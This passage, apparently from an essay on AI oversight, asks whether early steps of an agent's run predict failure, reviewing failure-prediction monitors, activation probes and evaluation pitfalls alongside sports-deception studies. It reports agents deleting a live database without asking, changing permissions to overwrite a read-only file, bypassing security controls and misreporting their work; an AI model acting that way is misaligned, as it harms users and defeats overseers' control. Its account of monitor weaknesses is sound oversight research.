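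In the final test, one player kept the habit and the other spread her throws evenly. The goalkeepers who had learned the habit improved against the player who kept it and got worse against the player who had dropped it. The other group hardly changed. The evidence is modest because the analysis included only 19 goalkeepers and both results depend on one-tailed tests (p = 0.027 and p = 0.047).

A goalkeeper could make this mistake even after reading the thrower's arm correctly. If 75% of throws go top-left and about 8% go to each other corner, the odds are 9 to 1 for top-left over bottom-right. An arm movement that is three times as common before bottom-right throws as before top-left throws reduces those odds to 3 to 1, still in favour of top-left. If the thrower starts using all corners equally, the same movement should favour bottom-right by 3 to 1, but a goalkeeper who relies on the old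 base rate will still favour top-left. An overseer could make the same error after a developer updates an agent.

Mann and colleagues found tentative signs that the changes came mainly from judgements of height, which a thrower's movements may show less clearly than side. That might explain why their goalkeepers did worse when the habit stopped and Ji and Zhou's did not. Mann and colleagues also found that people can believe in habits that don't exist. Seven of the ten goalkeepers who had trained on evenly spread throws said afterwards that both players favoured a corner, although some may have felt they were expected to say yes.

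Opponents can exploit such expectations. Müller and colleagues note that when a baseball pitcher is behind in the count, the batter may expect a fastball and pay less attention to the pitcher's movements. The pitcher may then throw a curveball.

### Fakes and disguises

An opponent can also tamper with the cues. *Extending Research on Deception in Sport* (2019) distinguishes disguise, which withholds information, from deception, which supplies misleading information. A perfect disguise makes a movement equally likely before either outcome (a likelihood ratio of 1), so viewers learn nothing from watching. Deception leads viewers to expect one outcome from a movement that often precedes the opposite one, so they can do worse than guessing.

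In a rugby side-step, the attacker pretends to run one way and then cuts the other. In *Anticipation skill and susceptibility to deceptive movement*, Jackson, Warren and Abernethy (2006) showed 14 skilled and 14 novice players films of runners changing direction with and without a fake. The fakes fooled the novices but not the skilled players.

Brault, Bideau and colleagues (2012), in *Detecting Deception in Movement*, measured how badly novices detect deceptive movements. They recorded rugby players from the French league trying to run past a real defender, and kept eight fakes that had moved the defender at least 5 cm the wrong way and four runs without a fake. Fourteen professionals and 14 students who had never played rugby watched these runs in a virtual-reality headset. The picture stopped when the attacker's foot landed just before the first change of direction, or 100, 200 or 300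 ms later.

At the 100 ms cut-off, the professionals judged 82% of the fakes correctly and the students 24%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The students could still tell fakes from honest runs to some extent. They expected the attacker to go the way he first moved on 97% of honest runs and 76% of fakes, a d′ of about 1.2. Much of their difficulty came from a tendency to believe that first movement. Two-thirds of the runs were fakes, so this tendency caused more errors than it would against attackers who rarely fake.

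A cue is hard to fake when the outcome physically depends on it. An attacker who shifts too much weight in the false direction can't cut back, so the centre of mass moves less in a fake than in an honest run. The attacker can exaggerate movements of the head, upper trunk and outside foot because these don't determine where the attacker ends up.

To estimate which movements viewers used, Brault and colleagues calculated a quantity called tau for each body part:

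τ = x / ẋ,

where x is the distance or angle left before that part reaches its furthest point and ẋ is the speed at which the gap is closing. A gap of 10 cm closing at 50 cm per second has a tau of 0.2 seconds. The tau of the centre of mass accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the professionals' accuracy, while the tau of the upper trunk was the best predictor for the students, at two-thirds. These are correlations between movements that happen together, and for the students the head did almost as well as the trunk (60%). Hiding or freezing one body part at a time would be a stronger test of what each group relied on.

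In a second experiment, 12 professionals and 12 students moved to intercept the attacker, with no cut-off. The professionals waited an average of 268 ms before moving, compared with 193 ms for the students. They first moved the wrong way on 14% of fakes, compared with 42% for the students, and finished closer to the attacker. Waiting the extra 75 ms gave them a more reliable cue, which outweighed the later start. The delay would be harder to justify if the next movement could do irreversible damage.

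In other sports, expertise seems to protect less against fakes than Jackson and colleagues found. *How to Trick Your Opponent* (2017), a review of 24 articles, reports that fakes made anticipation worse in 17 of the 21 studies that compared them with genuine movements. Experts did better than novices in 16 studies, but in most of these the fakes reduced both groups' accuracy, though the experts' fell less. In one study of French boxing, the more skilled boxers reacted to fakes more often than the less skilled ones. In *Deceptive Body Movements Reverse Spatial Cueing in Soccer* (2014), a step-over often led both skilled and less skilled players to predict the wrong direction. Learning to read early cues may even make people easier to fool, because, as *Seeing the Bigger Picture* points out, skilled opponents can use those cues to convey a false intention.

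### When experience can be trusted

Years of practice taught the rugby professionals to tell a fake from an honest run, but experience doesn't always teach this kind of skill. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, sets out two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. First, the environment must contain valid cues, which are things a person could notice that have a stable relationship to what happens next. Second, the expert must have had an adequate chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

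Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions reasonably well. A baby who is developing a serious infection shows early signs, and the nurses see many babies and soon find out which ones were ill. Some nurses could recognise an infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular incidents and identified a range of cues, including some that were missing from the medical literature and a few that were the opposite of the signs in adults. They then built a course to teach the cues to new nurses. Kahneman and Klein give no hit or false-alarm rates, and interviews about remembered cases could easily miss babies whom a nurse wrongly suspected of being ill.

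Long-term political forecasting fails the first condition. Philip Tetlock followed such forecasts for 15 years and found that highly educated, experienced specialists did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that large historical developments are too complex to foresee far ahead. Forecasters also get slow and ambiguous feedback, but neither more practice nor better feedback would help, because there is no cue to learn.

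People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often had a feeling that certain patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he infected them and his predictions came true. An overseer who stops every suspicious run has a milder version of this problem, because they never learn which warnings were false alarms.

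Even valid cues may be too weak for people to use. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared experts' judgements with those of simple formulas. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies and the experts in eight, while the other 65 showed no difference. A formula can pick up a faint pattern across many cases and apply it consistently, whereas people given the same case twice often reach different conclusions. So even if a statistical monitor predicts an agent's failures slightly better than chance, an overseer may not be able to learn to do the same.

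Overseers also cannot judge their own skill by how sure they feel. Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt certain that he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he still felt certain about each new candidate. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often depends on whether the evidence is consistent, and weak, redundant evidence can be very consistent. A good fake also presents a clear picture, and in the side-step experiment by Jackson and colleagues, both skilled and novice viewers were more confident about runs with a fake than about runs without one.

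## How much an agent's first steps reveal about how its run will end

Kahneman and Klein's first condition for trusting an expert's intuition is that valid cues exist. A program trained on thousands of finished runs can help check whether an agent's early steps contain such cues, by forecasting from the first few steps how new runs will end. If such programs can't tell failing runs from successful runs of the same task, human overseers may also learn little from those steps.

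### How the predictors work

Most of these programs learn from finished runs. Researchers cut each run into prefixes, label every prefix with the run's final outcome and train a statistical model to predict the label. In the shop's case, even the prefix at step 1, where the agent only lists some files, would carry the label "failure", so the model needs many runs to learn which steps matter. On a new run, the model updates its risk score after each step. Researchers set the alarm threshold by deciding what share of successful runs they are willing to interrupt.

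PrefixGuard, a monitor built by Huang and colleagues, turns each step into a short record of the tool the agent used, what it asked for and what came back. It sorts these records into a small number of event types, and a neural network updates its estimate of the risk of failure after each new event. The network keeps a running summary of earlier events, so a failed command can raise the estimate more after five similar failures than after none. The researchers tested PrefixGuard on browser, dialogue, coding and command-line tasks, using runs from agents built on 39 language models. With the threshold set for 10% false alarms, it caught between 56% and 93% of failed runs, depending on the kind of task. On average, the first alarm came with 15% to 39% of the run left.

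An earlier version of the same monitor shows that a high score doesn't guarantee early warnings. On the browser tasks, Huang and colleagues reported 0.90 out of 1 for the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a monitor ranks risky prefixes above safe ones. But with about the same limit on false alarms, the monitor gave an early warning in only 0.7% of failed runs. Many of the failures became distinguishable from successes only near the end of the run.

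Zhang and colleagues trained their AgentForesight monitor on pairs of prefixes that differ by a single turn. The shorter prefix stops just before the decisive error and is labelled "continue", while the longer one includes the error and is labelled "alarm". In the shop's run, the monitor should output "continue" at step 2 and "alarm" at step 3. It would warn of the deletion in advance, but only by detecting a mistake the agent had already made. AgentForesight beat the strongest of the larger models in the comparison by 19.9% on the main accuracy score, and its estimates of where the error lay were about three times closer. However, the training data are tidier than the runs a monitor would see in real oversight. The researchers inserted some of the errors themselves, and they discarded successful runs that contained any invalid tool calls, so the runs labelled safe include no harmless mistakes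 of that kind.

Testing an agent on a large benchmark can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this cost with *EarlyEval*, which stops runs once the outcome is clear. In one 45-step run, for example, the agent made the correct one-line repair at step 23 and did not change the source code again. EarlyEval uses two sets of decision trees, one to predict success and one to predict failure, based on several hundred features such as the number of errors so far, whether the agent has run any tests, and the wording of the task. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real software problems, it stopped about 35% of runs, predicted 95% of their outcomes correctly and saved 26% of the agents' steps. Across three benchmarks, it saved 13% to 26% of steps at 89% to 97% accuracy.

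EarlyEval's training data included no runs by the agents in that test, but it did include other agents' attempts at the same tasks. On SWE-bench, EarlyEval could also compare the agent's work with a correct solution. An overseer usually has neither earlier attempts at the same task to learn from nor a correct solution to compare against.

In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model called FailFast to read a coding task and the agent's latest eight steps and predict whether the run would fail. They trained it on the final outcomes of runs and on the results of tests run on the agent's half-finished work. They then tested it on 500 runs by the model Qwen3.6-27B, of which 167 failed. At its strictest setting, FailFast caught 51 of the failures and raised 16 false alarms. A rule based only on how many steps the agent had taken caught 33, with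 the same number of false alarms.

Other researchers study the agent's activations, the numbers that a language model computes as it processes text. They use a linear probe, which multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to give a risk score. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested such probes on three small models playing a text-based crafting game and buying goods in a simulated web shop. In the game, the probe for Qwen-2.5-7B reached an AUROC of 0.86 after one round. By checking the agent at each of the first six rounds and stopping runs that scored as risky, the researchers could avoid generating 60% of the text while letting 90% of the successful runs finish. *Goal-Drift Probes* reports an AUROC of 0.989 three steps before failure for a similar model on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks.

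### Hard tasks and failing runs

These figures may overstate how much warning agents' early steps give, because they come from runs of many tasks mixed together, and some tasks are much harder than others. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give the example of two programming tasks from Django, a toolkit for building websites. An agent attempted each task ten times, solving task 10914 nine times and task 10973 once. Without looking at any run, a predictor could give each one its task's failure rate as a risk score, which is 0.1 for the first task and 0.9 for the second.

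There are ten failed runs and ten successful ones, which form 100 pairs of one failure and one success:

| Failed run from | Successful run from | Pairs | Correctly ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10973 | 10914 | 9 × 9 = 81 | 81 |
| 10914 | 10973 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |
| 10914 | 10914 | 1 × 9 = 9 | 4.5 (all ties) |
| 10973 | 10973 | 9 × 1 = 9 | 4.5 (all ties) |

The predictor ranks 90 of the 100 pairs correctly, so its pooled AUROC, calculated over all the runs, is 0.900. Its within-task AUROC is exactly 0.500, because it gives every run of a task the same score, based on the task's difficulty, and so can't predict which attempts will fail.

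The same count works for any number of tasks. Let P be the number of failed runs and N the number of successful ones, and let P_u and N_u be the numbers for one agent attempting one task. There are P × N pairs in all, and the share that come from the same agent and task is

w = Σ P_u N_u / (P × N).

If the predictor ranks a share A_within of the same-task pairs correctly and a share A_cross of the rest, the number of correctly ranked pairs is A_within × wPN + A_cross × (1 − w)PN. Dividing by PN gives

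A_pooled = w × A_within + (1 − w) × A_cross.

In the Django example, w is 0.18 and A_cross is 81/82, or 0.988, so the pooled AUROC is 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90. (Where a collection includes several agents, the cross pairs can differ in agent as well as task.)

The share of pairs that come from the same task, w, shrinks quickly as tasks are added, because each run has only a few partners from its own task but many from others. In a collection of 500 tasks with ten attempts each, only about 0.07% of the pairs came from the same task. If a monitor for those runs went from guessing to perfectly telling apart attempts at the same task, and nothing else changed, its pooled AUROC would rise by only 0.0003. The pooled figure is therefore almost no evidence of whether a monitor can recognise a failing run.

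A predictor can reach the high scores that researchers report by using only the difficulty of the task. In a collection of 80,036 coding runs by three Llama 3 models, a predictor based only on how often each model failed each task had a pooled AUROC of 0.945. On LiveClawBench, which covers ten subject areas, the agent's failure rate on its other attempts at the task gave 0.894, while the complete record of the run gave 0.726. Using both gave 0.923, which is 0.029 higher than the failure rate alone.

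This is partly because the task often determines whether the agent succeeds. Across the collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined, 22% to 41% of agent-task pairs included both a success and a failure. In the rest, the agent solved the task either every time or never, although some of that consistency will be luck because there were only a few attempts per pair.

### What the first turns add

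For the combinations with both outcomes, a within-task AUROC can show what the run itself reveals. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained predictors on features such as message lengths, error words, repetition and the variety of tools used. A turn here is one round of the agent's activity. The results for the Llama 3 runs were:

| Turns available | Runs that got this far | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC | Equivalent share of failures with an unmistakable sign |
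|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79,929 | 0.644 | 0.517 | 3% |
| 5 | 77,951 | 0.686 | 0.543 | 9% |
| 10 | 63,657 | 0.722 | 0.599 | 20% |
| 20 | 35,554 | 0.746 | 0.653 | 31% |

The last column illustrates the within-task figures as a share of failing runs, π. Suppose this share already shows a sign that no successful run shows, and the other failures look exactly like successes. A perfect judge would rank the failures with the sign above every success and could only guess about the others, so its AUROC would be π + (1 − π)/2, which gives π = 2 × AUROC − 1. Huang and colleagues use the same division into visible and invisible failures to calculate a ceiling for their own scores. Real signs are rarely unmistakable, so a larger share of failures probably show weaker signs.

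The figure at five turns is close to the earlier example of 0.55, which was barely better than warning at random. Under the same equal-spread assumption, an overseer who matched the predictor's ability at 20 turns and interrupted one successful run in ten would catch about 23% of failures. More than half of all runs had already ended by turn 20.

Runs become more informative as they go on, at least for these models. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues followed only the 63,657 runs that reached ten turns, within-task AUROC still climbed from 0.509 at one turn to 0.598 at ten. The rise therefore can't be explained just by easy-to-predict failures lasting longer.

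Early steps did not help predict how runs by a stronger model would end. In 67,074 runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B, a much larger coding model, within-task AUROC stayed between 0.494 and 0.501 from two turns to twenty, no better than guessing. Pooled AUROC stayed at 0.66 to 0.67, so a researcher who looked only at that figure would have thought the predictor worked. The test's small set of eight features doesn't seem to explain the result. Using only those features changed the Llama 3 scores by at most 0.035, and EarlyEval, which uses many more, also had a within-task AUROC between 0.45 and 0.52 on the Qwen runs through the first five steps. That figure was still below 0.58 at the end of the run, while EarlyEval's pooled AUROC was as high as 0.72 before the agent had done anything.

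Seventeen models attempted the tasks in LiveClawBench. Within-task AUROC fell as the models became more capable (rank correlation −0.66), from 0.832 for the weakest model to 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. The Llama models followed the same pattern at ten turns, with an AUROC of 0.636 for the smallest and 0.569 for the largest.

The figures for single models on LiveClawBench are rough. Each model made about three attempts per task, and the benchmark yielded only 1,000 same-task pairs, or roughly 59 per model. With so few pairs, guessing would typically score within 0.07 or 0.08 of 0.5. The results for the two strongest models are therefore consistent with guessing, and the 0.444 doesn't mean that their warning signs point the wrong way. Luck is an unlikely explanation for the weakest model's higher result. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues treat the trend as an association, since the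 models differ in more than capability. If the trend holds, overseers will find it harder to foresee failures from an agent's first steps as developers replace weak agents with stronger ones.

### A cut-off that gives the answer away

Some researchers cut runs at a percentage of their final length, for instance after the first quarter. A reader who knows the percentage can then work out how long the whole run was. If the first quarter is five turns, the run lasted 20. Where failing runs tend to be longer or shorter than successful ones, this length hints at the outcome. Someone watching a live run wouldn't have that hint, because the run hasn't ended yet.

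Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured the leak from run length using Automata, an earlier predictor that they rebuilt from its published description. Given the first 25% of each run, Automata had an AUROC of 0.630. This fell to 0.566 when they cut the runs at a fixed turn and showed it a similar number of turns. Final run length alone gave an AUROC of 0.614.

Researchers decide where to stop the sports films by counting back from the moment of contact. The length of a clip doesn't reveal where the serve will go, as long as serves to the left and right take about equally long. Agents' runs vary far more in length, so an experiment that asks people to predict how runs will end should stop every recording after the same number of steps. Otherwise, participants could learn to judge by the recording's length.

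### Why other studies find an earlier signal

The 0.86 that Ruan and colleagues found after one round may be higher than the within-task figures near 0.5 partly because their main results pool all the tasks. They pooled them even though they had eight attempts at each task in the crafting game and four at each in the web shop. They tested every probe on tasks it had not trained on, which stops it from memorising particular tasks, but it can still learn what hard tasks have in common.

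Ruan and colleagues also compared the probe with a scorer based on the agent's visible behaviour. In the first round, this scorer did barely better than chance, and they concluded that failure can be detected in activations before it can be detected in behaviour. But the scorer used the length of the text, the probability the model gave to its own words and the number of error messages. It had no access to the task description, whereas the activations reflect both the description and the agent's response to it. The probe may have been recognising difficult recipes, so it would have been fairer to compare it with a program that read the recipe.

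One of their results is harder to explain by task difficulty. When the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, used the web shop, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.591 in the first round to 0.896 in the third. The task didn't change between rounds, so the probe was probably detecting something about how the run was going. Part of the rise may have come from a change in which runs were still active. A within-task signal would also be least surprising in small models that fail within a few rounds.

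Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues ran their own linear probes on the activations of two models repairing software, with ten attempts per problem. After one to ten turns, within-task AUROC averaged 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other, where 0.5 is chance. Their data for the second model ruled out an AUROC of about 0.554 or more. The probes did work, since they could identify which software project the agent was repairing with an AUROC of up to 1.00. The activations held plenty of information about the task but hardly any that a linear probe could use to tell which attempt would fail.

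*Goal-Drift Probes* is open to a similar objection, because its probes could also identify the agent's task with 83.4% accuracy. According to the abstract, the signal survives when the researchers remove information about the step number and when they test on new types of task, but the abstract mentions no comparison between runs of the same task. The warning time is also hard to use in practice, because researchers can find the point "three steps before failure" in a finished run, but an overseer watching a live run doesn't know when the failure will come.

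FailFast comes closest to the comparison needed here, between successful and failed runs of the same task. Wang and colleagues trained it partly on pairs of such runs at a similar stage, which pushes it to rely on differences between them. Their tests again pooled 100 tasks, but they give some evidence that the agent's behaviour matters. At a setting that allowed 15% false alarms, FailFast caught 58% of failures with the agent's recent steps and 45% without them. The task and the time elapsed can therefore account for much of its success, though perhaps not all of it.

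FailFast also waits, allowing no alarms during the first 20 steps of runs that could last up to 100, because Wang and colleagues found the opening steps too noisy. This fits the Llama 3 results, where the signal was weak at five turns and clearer at 20. An alarm that can't sound until after step 20 would not have helped the shop, whose database was gone by step 8.

The studies disagree less than their headline figures suggest. The high scores come from pooling different tasks, using later steps, testing small models, or some combination of these. None shows that the first steps strongly predict how a capable agent's run will end when runs of the same task are compared.

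### What a robot's camera can add

Robots might be easier to read than software agents, because a slipping grip can be visible before the object falls. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, built a monitor that produces two risk scores. The first is based on the current camera image. For the second, the monitor predicts the main features of the image that will follow the robot's next movements, and scores that prediction. The researchers added the second score because a run can look normal until the bad movement begins.

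The monitor was trained on whole runs, with no labels marking where anything went wrong. Every picture from a successful run got a target risk of zero. In a failed run, the target rose steadily from zero at the start to one at the end, because early pictures may still look normal.

On ten simulated tasks, a robot controlled by the model OpenVLA succeeded 54% of the time. Liu and colleagues measured each monitor's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures it flags and the share of successes it doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. The camera score alone gave a balanced accuracy of 0.744. Its first alarm came on average 45% of the way through a failed run, with missed failures counted as 100%. Adding the look-ahead score raised balanced accuracy to 0.770 and moved the average first alarm up to 33%. Raising alarms more readily would also have produced earlier warnings, but would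 not necessarily have improved balanced accuracy.

These figures also mix tasks, so they can't be compared directly with the within-task results for software agents. An alarm a third of the way through a run may also be detecting a failure that has already happened rather than predicting one, since a robot that drops a cup early may keep moving for the rest of its allotted time.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a system that checks for two signs of failure: camera images unlike those from successful runs, and proposed movements that scatter widely instead of following one or a few clear plans. FIPER warns only when both signs persist, because a robot can often cope with an unfamiliar scene and may hesitate briefly in a run that succeeds. It is trained only on successful runs, so it has no record of which tasks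 often fail, although an unusually hard starting position might still produce unfamiliar images. In five simulated and real settings, it predicted failures more accurately and sooner than previous methods.

FIPER measures how scattered the robot's plans are by having its control program generate many possible next movements, of which the robot carries out only one. A person watching the robot could see the unfamiliar scene but not this scatter, so even for robots, an overseer who has only the camera picture may miss part of the warning.

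### What weak predictors mean for human overseers

The results for software agents cast doubt on the first premise for the opening steps of a capable agent's run. If failures commonly followed a burst of errors or a repeated command in the first five turns, the predictors should have detected the pattern, because they count such events. According to Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, no early monitor they tested came close to being accurate enough to make stopping runs worthwhile.

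People might still do better than a predictor with a low score. A score of 0.54 shows that the prefix contains at least that much information, but a better reader might find more. The predictors mostly used counts, word frequencies and weighted sums. These could capture that the shop's agent had opened a settings file and searched a database, but an agent doing the job properly might do the same. They couldn't capture whether the agent had good reason to call "orders_copy" a test copy.

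There must still be some limit to how much the first steps can reveal, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Two runs can be identical for five steps and then diverge, and no person or machine could tell them apart at step 5. The studies don't show how often this happens.

There is also some evidence that reading for meaning isn't enough. Huang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large language model with no special training for the task, to read a sample of 200 prefixes and judge the risk of failure within the next three steps. It did no better than a simple program that looks for unusual patterns of activity. Wang and colleagues tried a version of FailFast nearly seven times as large, and in most of their comparisons it caught fewer failures than the original. But neither test compared runs of the same task, and people may not have the same difficulties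 as models.

For now, overseers have better evidence about which tasks an agent tends to fail than about whether a particular attempt is failing. That evidence can help them decide which runs to watch closely and which tasks to do themselves. Within a run, their best chance of beating the predictors is to know something that isn't in the record. The shop's owner could have objected at step 3 by remembering that "orders_copy" was the live database, but an overseer hired from outside wouldn't have known that and would have found the agent's guess plausible.

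## Which warning signs appear in an agent's record

An overseer who doesn't know what "orders_copy" is can judge the run only from its record. Studies of failed runs suggest what to look for. But a mistake is a warning sign only if it appears more often in failed runs than in successful ones, and many studies count mistakes only in failed runs.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, traced where 1,184 failed runs went wrong. The agents were built on seven language models and worked on command-line tasks. A language model drafted an account of each failure, and two people then read the whole run and decided on the labels. The median failed run lasted 27 steps, while the median decisive error came at step 7.

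The most common cause, in 31% of failed runs, was acting on an unverified assumption, as the shop's agent did. Agents lacked the necessary knowledge in 24% and neglected a stated requirement in 15%. In 58% of the failures, the information needed to avoid the error was available, but the agent ignored, forgot or misread it. An overseer might have caught some of these errors if the record also contained that information.

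### What an overseer could look for

Repeating an action is the easiest sign to see. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a set of test tasks for phone agents, one failing agent running Qwen3.5 made 38 identical swipes in a row. A rule that flags three or more near-identical actions in a row worked well for that model, catching 60 of 119 failures. With stronger models, it also flagged harmless scrolling.

An agent can also act before it has the information it needs. The shop's agent deleted orders before checking which database it was connected to. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) looks for such moments by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same web task from the last state that both reached. In some pairs, the failing agent ended its run there, while the successful agent inspected more of the page or opened another. These comparisons don't show how often hasty agents succeed, though some do.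 *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,136 successful and 679 failed coding runs on 47 tasks. In 19 of the successful runs, the agent made a quick repair and never checked it.

An agent's stated reasoning may show that it has settled early on one explanation. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, one agent had to set up a shared folder and received a message that "sudo", a program for running commands with administrator rights, was not found. The message meant only that the program wasn't available, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder and put it in the wrong place.

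In 71% of successful runs, the agent made at least one error and recovered from it. These recoveries took a median of five steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts. A long series of repairs based on the same explanation may therefore be a better warning sign than the explanation itself, but Zhao and colleagues don't report how often successful runs begin with a wrong explanation.

Agents sometimes drop a requirement that they have just acknowledged. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario, based on users' reports, in which a programmer told an agent to correct two errors and leave everything else alone. The agent repeated the rules back and then rewrote much of the project. A run that never meets a requirement covered by the final tests must fail, but midway through, the agent may not have reached that requirement yet. Successful runs can also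 miss requirements that the tests don't cover. Sahoo and colleagues found 41 successful runs whose incomplete repairs the tests didn't catch.

An agent may also treat an unchecked result as confirmed, which is hard to spot because there may be no error message. Another agent in the command-line study tried to move into a project's folder, but the command failed silently. The agent assumed it had worked and built a whole website in the wrong folder. The first error message appeared 21 steps after the mistake, at step 23.

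*How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) describes a more visible version, in which the agent writes that it can't check its work but submits it anyway. This happened in four of 16 failed runs and one of 16 successful ones. If the behavior were equally common in both, a difference at least this large would still occur by chance about a third of the time.

Larger studies have counted some other signs in both failed and successful runs. *Gym-Anything* (2026) covers 2,280 failed and 701 successful runs by agents that operate ordinary software through its screen. The table gives the likelihood ratio for each sign.

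| Sign | Failed runs | Successful runs | Likelihood ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrying without working out what went wrong | 44.9% | 46.0% | 1.0 | Sahoo and colleagues |
| Taking redundant steps | 47.6% | 50.7% | 0.9 | Sahoo and colleagues |
| Going round the same cycle of actions | 44.5% | 33.6% | 1.3 | Sahoo and colleagues |
| Opening files that no known solution needs | 9.6% | 6.1% | 1.6 | Sahoo and colleagues |
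| Abandoning the program's own interface for another tool | 38% | 19% | 2.0 | *Gym-Anything* |
| Not responding to an error signal in time | 63% | 8% | 7.9 | Zhao and colleagues |

In these coding runs, the presence of retries or redundant steps was almost no help in predicting failure. How long they went on may matter more. Among runs with blind retries, those that failed wasted an average of 7.7 steps on them, compared with 5.6 for those that succeeded. Seeing a cycle would raise the estimated risk of failure among these coding runs only from 37% to 44%.

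The last row looks much stronger, but Zhao and colleagues' counting method exaggerates the difference. They included only responses made before a run became unrecoverable, which happened at around step 12 in the median failed run. The first visible sign of trouble typically came at about step 16, so many failing agents had no visible sign to respond to before that point.

All these counts cover whole runs, so they don't show which signs appear early. Task difficulty may also explain part of the differences, as it does for run length. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that failed coding runs were 14% to 112% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent. Among attempts at the same tasks, the gap shrank to 10%.

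### The first uncorrected critical error

A failed run usually contains good steps as well as bad ones, so anyone learning from it needs to know where it went wrong. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* places that point at the first uncorrected critical error, provided it is linked to the final failure. An error counts as corrected only if the agent changes its approach and makes real progress, so retrying a failed repair doesn't count.

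In one run, an agent had to set a due date in January 2030. At step 8, it clicked "Previous Month" instead of opening the list of years, and it clicked the button again at step 9. It later closed the calendar by accident, cycled through the same three buttons for 14 steps and ran out of time at step 30. The researchers put the critical error at step 8, so they label the prefixes that end before it "on track" and all later ones as heading for failure.

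The simpler method labels every prefix of a failed run as bad, which teaches the monitor the wrong cues. Suppose 100 runs all begin by opening a site's search page, and 60 of them later fail. The monitor learns to assign a 60% risk to opening the search page. That is the correct base rate, but it isn't evidence that anything has gone wrong. If the monitor stops every run with a risk above 50%, it will stop all 100 at the first step, including the 40 that would have succeeded. If the labels instead change only at the critical error, opening the search page is labeled as on track in all 100 runs, and the monitor has to rely on what happens later.

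The researchers trained the same monitors with each kind of label, using runs by agents built on five models. At a 50% threshold, the monitors trained on final outcomes wrongly stopped 87% to 93% of successful runs, while those trained on critical errors wrongly stopped about 28%.

Part of the improvement may come from lower risk scores rather than better cues. The new labels mark fewer prefixes as bad, which tends to lower every risk score and leads to fewer stops at any fixed threshold. Comparing the monitors at settings where they catch the same number of failures would show more clearly how much the cues improved.

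The labels are fairly consistent with human judgement. A language model, Gemini-3.5-Flash, chose the critical errors, and in a check on 150 failed runs, 80% of its choices were within one step of where people had placed the error. However, a monitor trained this way reacts to errors already made, as AgentForesight does. In the calendar run, the risk score crossed the threshold at step 8, with most of the run still to come, but a warning after the critical error wouldn't help if that error were deleting a database.

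### Which failures people find easy to notice

Mittal and colleagues sorted Reddit complaints about agents into 23 kinds of failure. They then asked 73 experienced agent users to read scenarios for five kinds each and rate how serious each failure was and how easy it was to notice, from 1 ("not at all easy") to 5 ("extremely easy"). Between 14 and 17 people rated each kind.

The failures that people rated as more serious also tended to be the ones they rated as harder to notice (rank correlation −0.61). The serious but hard-to-notice group included:

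- bypassing a security control
- taking a consequential step without asking
- handing work to other agents without permission
- giving a false account of what the agent had done.

In one scenario, a user had told an agent that a folder was read-only. The agent changed a file's permissions in the background and overwrote the file. The shop's agent also took a consequential step without asking when it deleted the orders.

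Mittal and colleagues suggest that social failures are easier to see because they appear in the agent's replies. Fifteen of the 17 people asked had experienced an agent giving in to a user who was wrong, and 13 of 16 had experienced excessive flattery or apology. Only five of 17 had experienced an agent bypassing a security control. Across all 23 kinds of failure, people had more often experienced those they rated easier to notice (rank correlation 0.46).

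People who had experienced a failure rated it about half a point easier to notice than people who only thought it plausible. This doesn't prove that experience makes failures easier to notice, because anyone who reports a failure must have noticed it at least once, and people who missed one may wrongly say it never happened to them. The ratings also come from memory or imagination and concern failures that have already occurred, so they don't measure how well anyone would spot warning signs in a live run.

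### Hiding part of the record

Sports scientists hide an arm or a racket to find out whether viewers' predictions depend on it. Researchers could similarly hide parts of an agent's record: the agent's stated reasoning, its actions, the outputs that came back, and any summaries it wrote.

Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, come close to this experiment with automatic predictors. They had agents attempt each task 50 times and kept only tasks with both successes and failures. A program converted the text of each step into a list of numbers. For each task, a predictor learned from about 33 attempts with known outcomes and then judged the rest, which gives a within-task AUROC. The following results are for the model Qwen3-Next-80B on simulated customer-service tasks:

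| What the predictor received | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|
| Actions only | 0.910 |
| Tool outputs and customers' replies only | 0.878 |
| Actions, outputs and replies | 0.910 |
| Stated reasoning only | 0.886 |
| Everything | 0.906 |

The reasoning alone gave an AUROC of 0.886, where guessing gives 0.5. But hiding it while leaving everything else visible only raised the AUROC from 0.906 to 0.910. This resembles the earlier example, in which the arm and the racket each reveal a shot's direction, so hiding either one makes no difference. Actions and outputs also overlapped heavily. Across three models and three sets of tasks, the scores for actions alone and outputs alone never differed by more than 0.041, and neither was consistently better.

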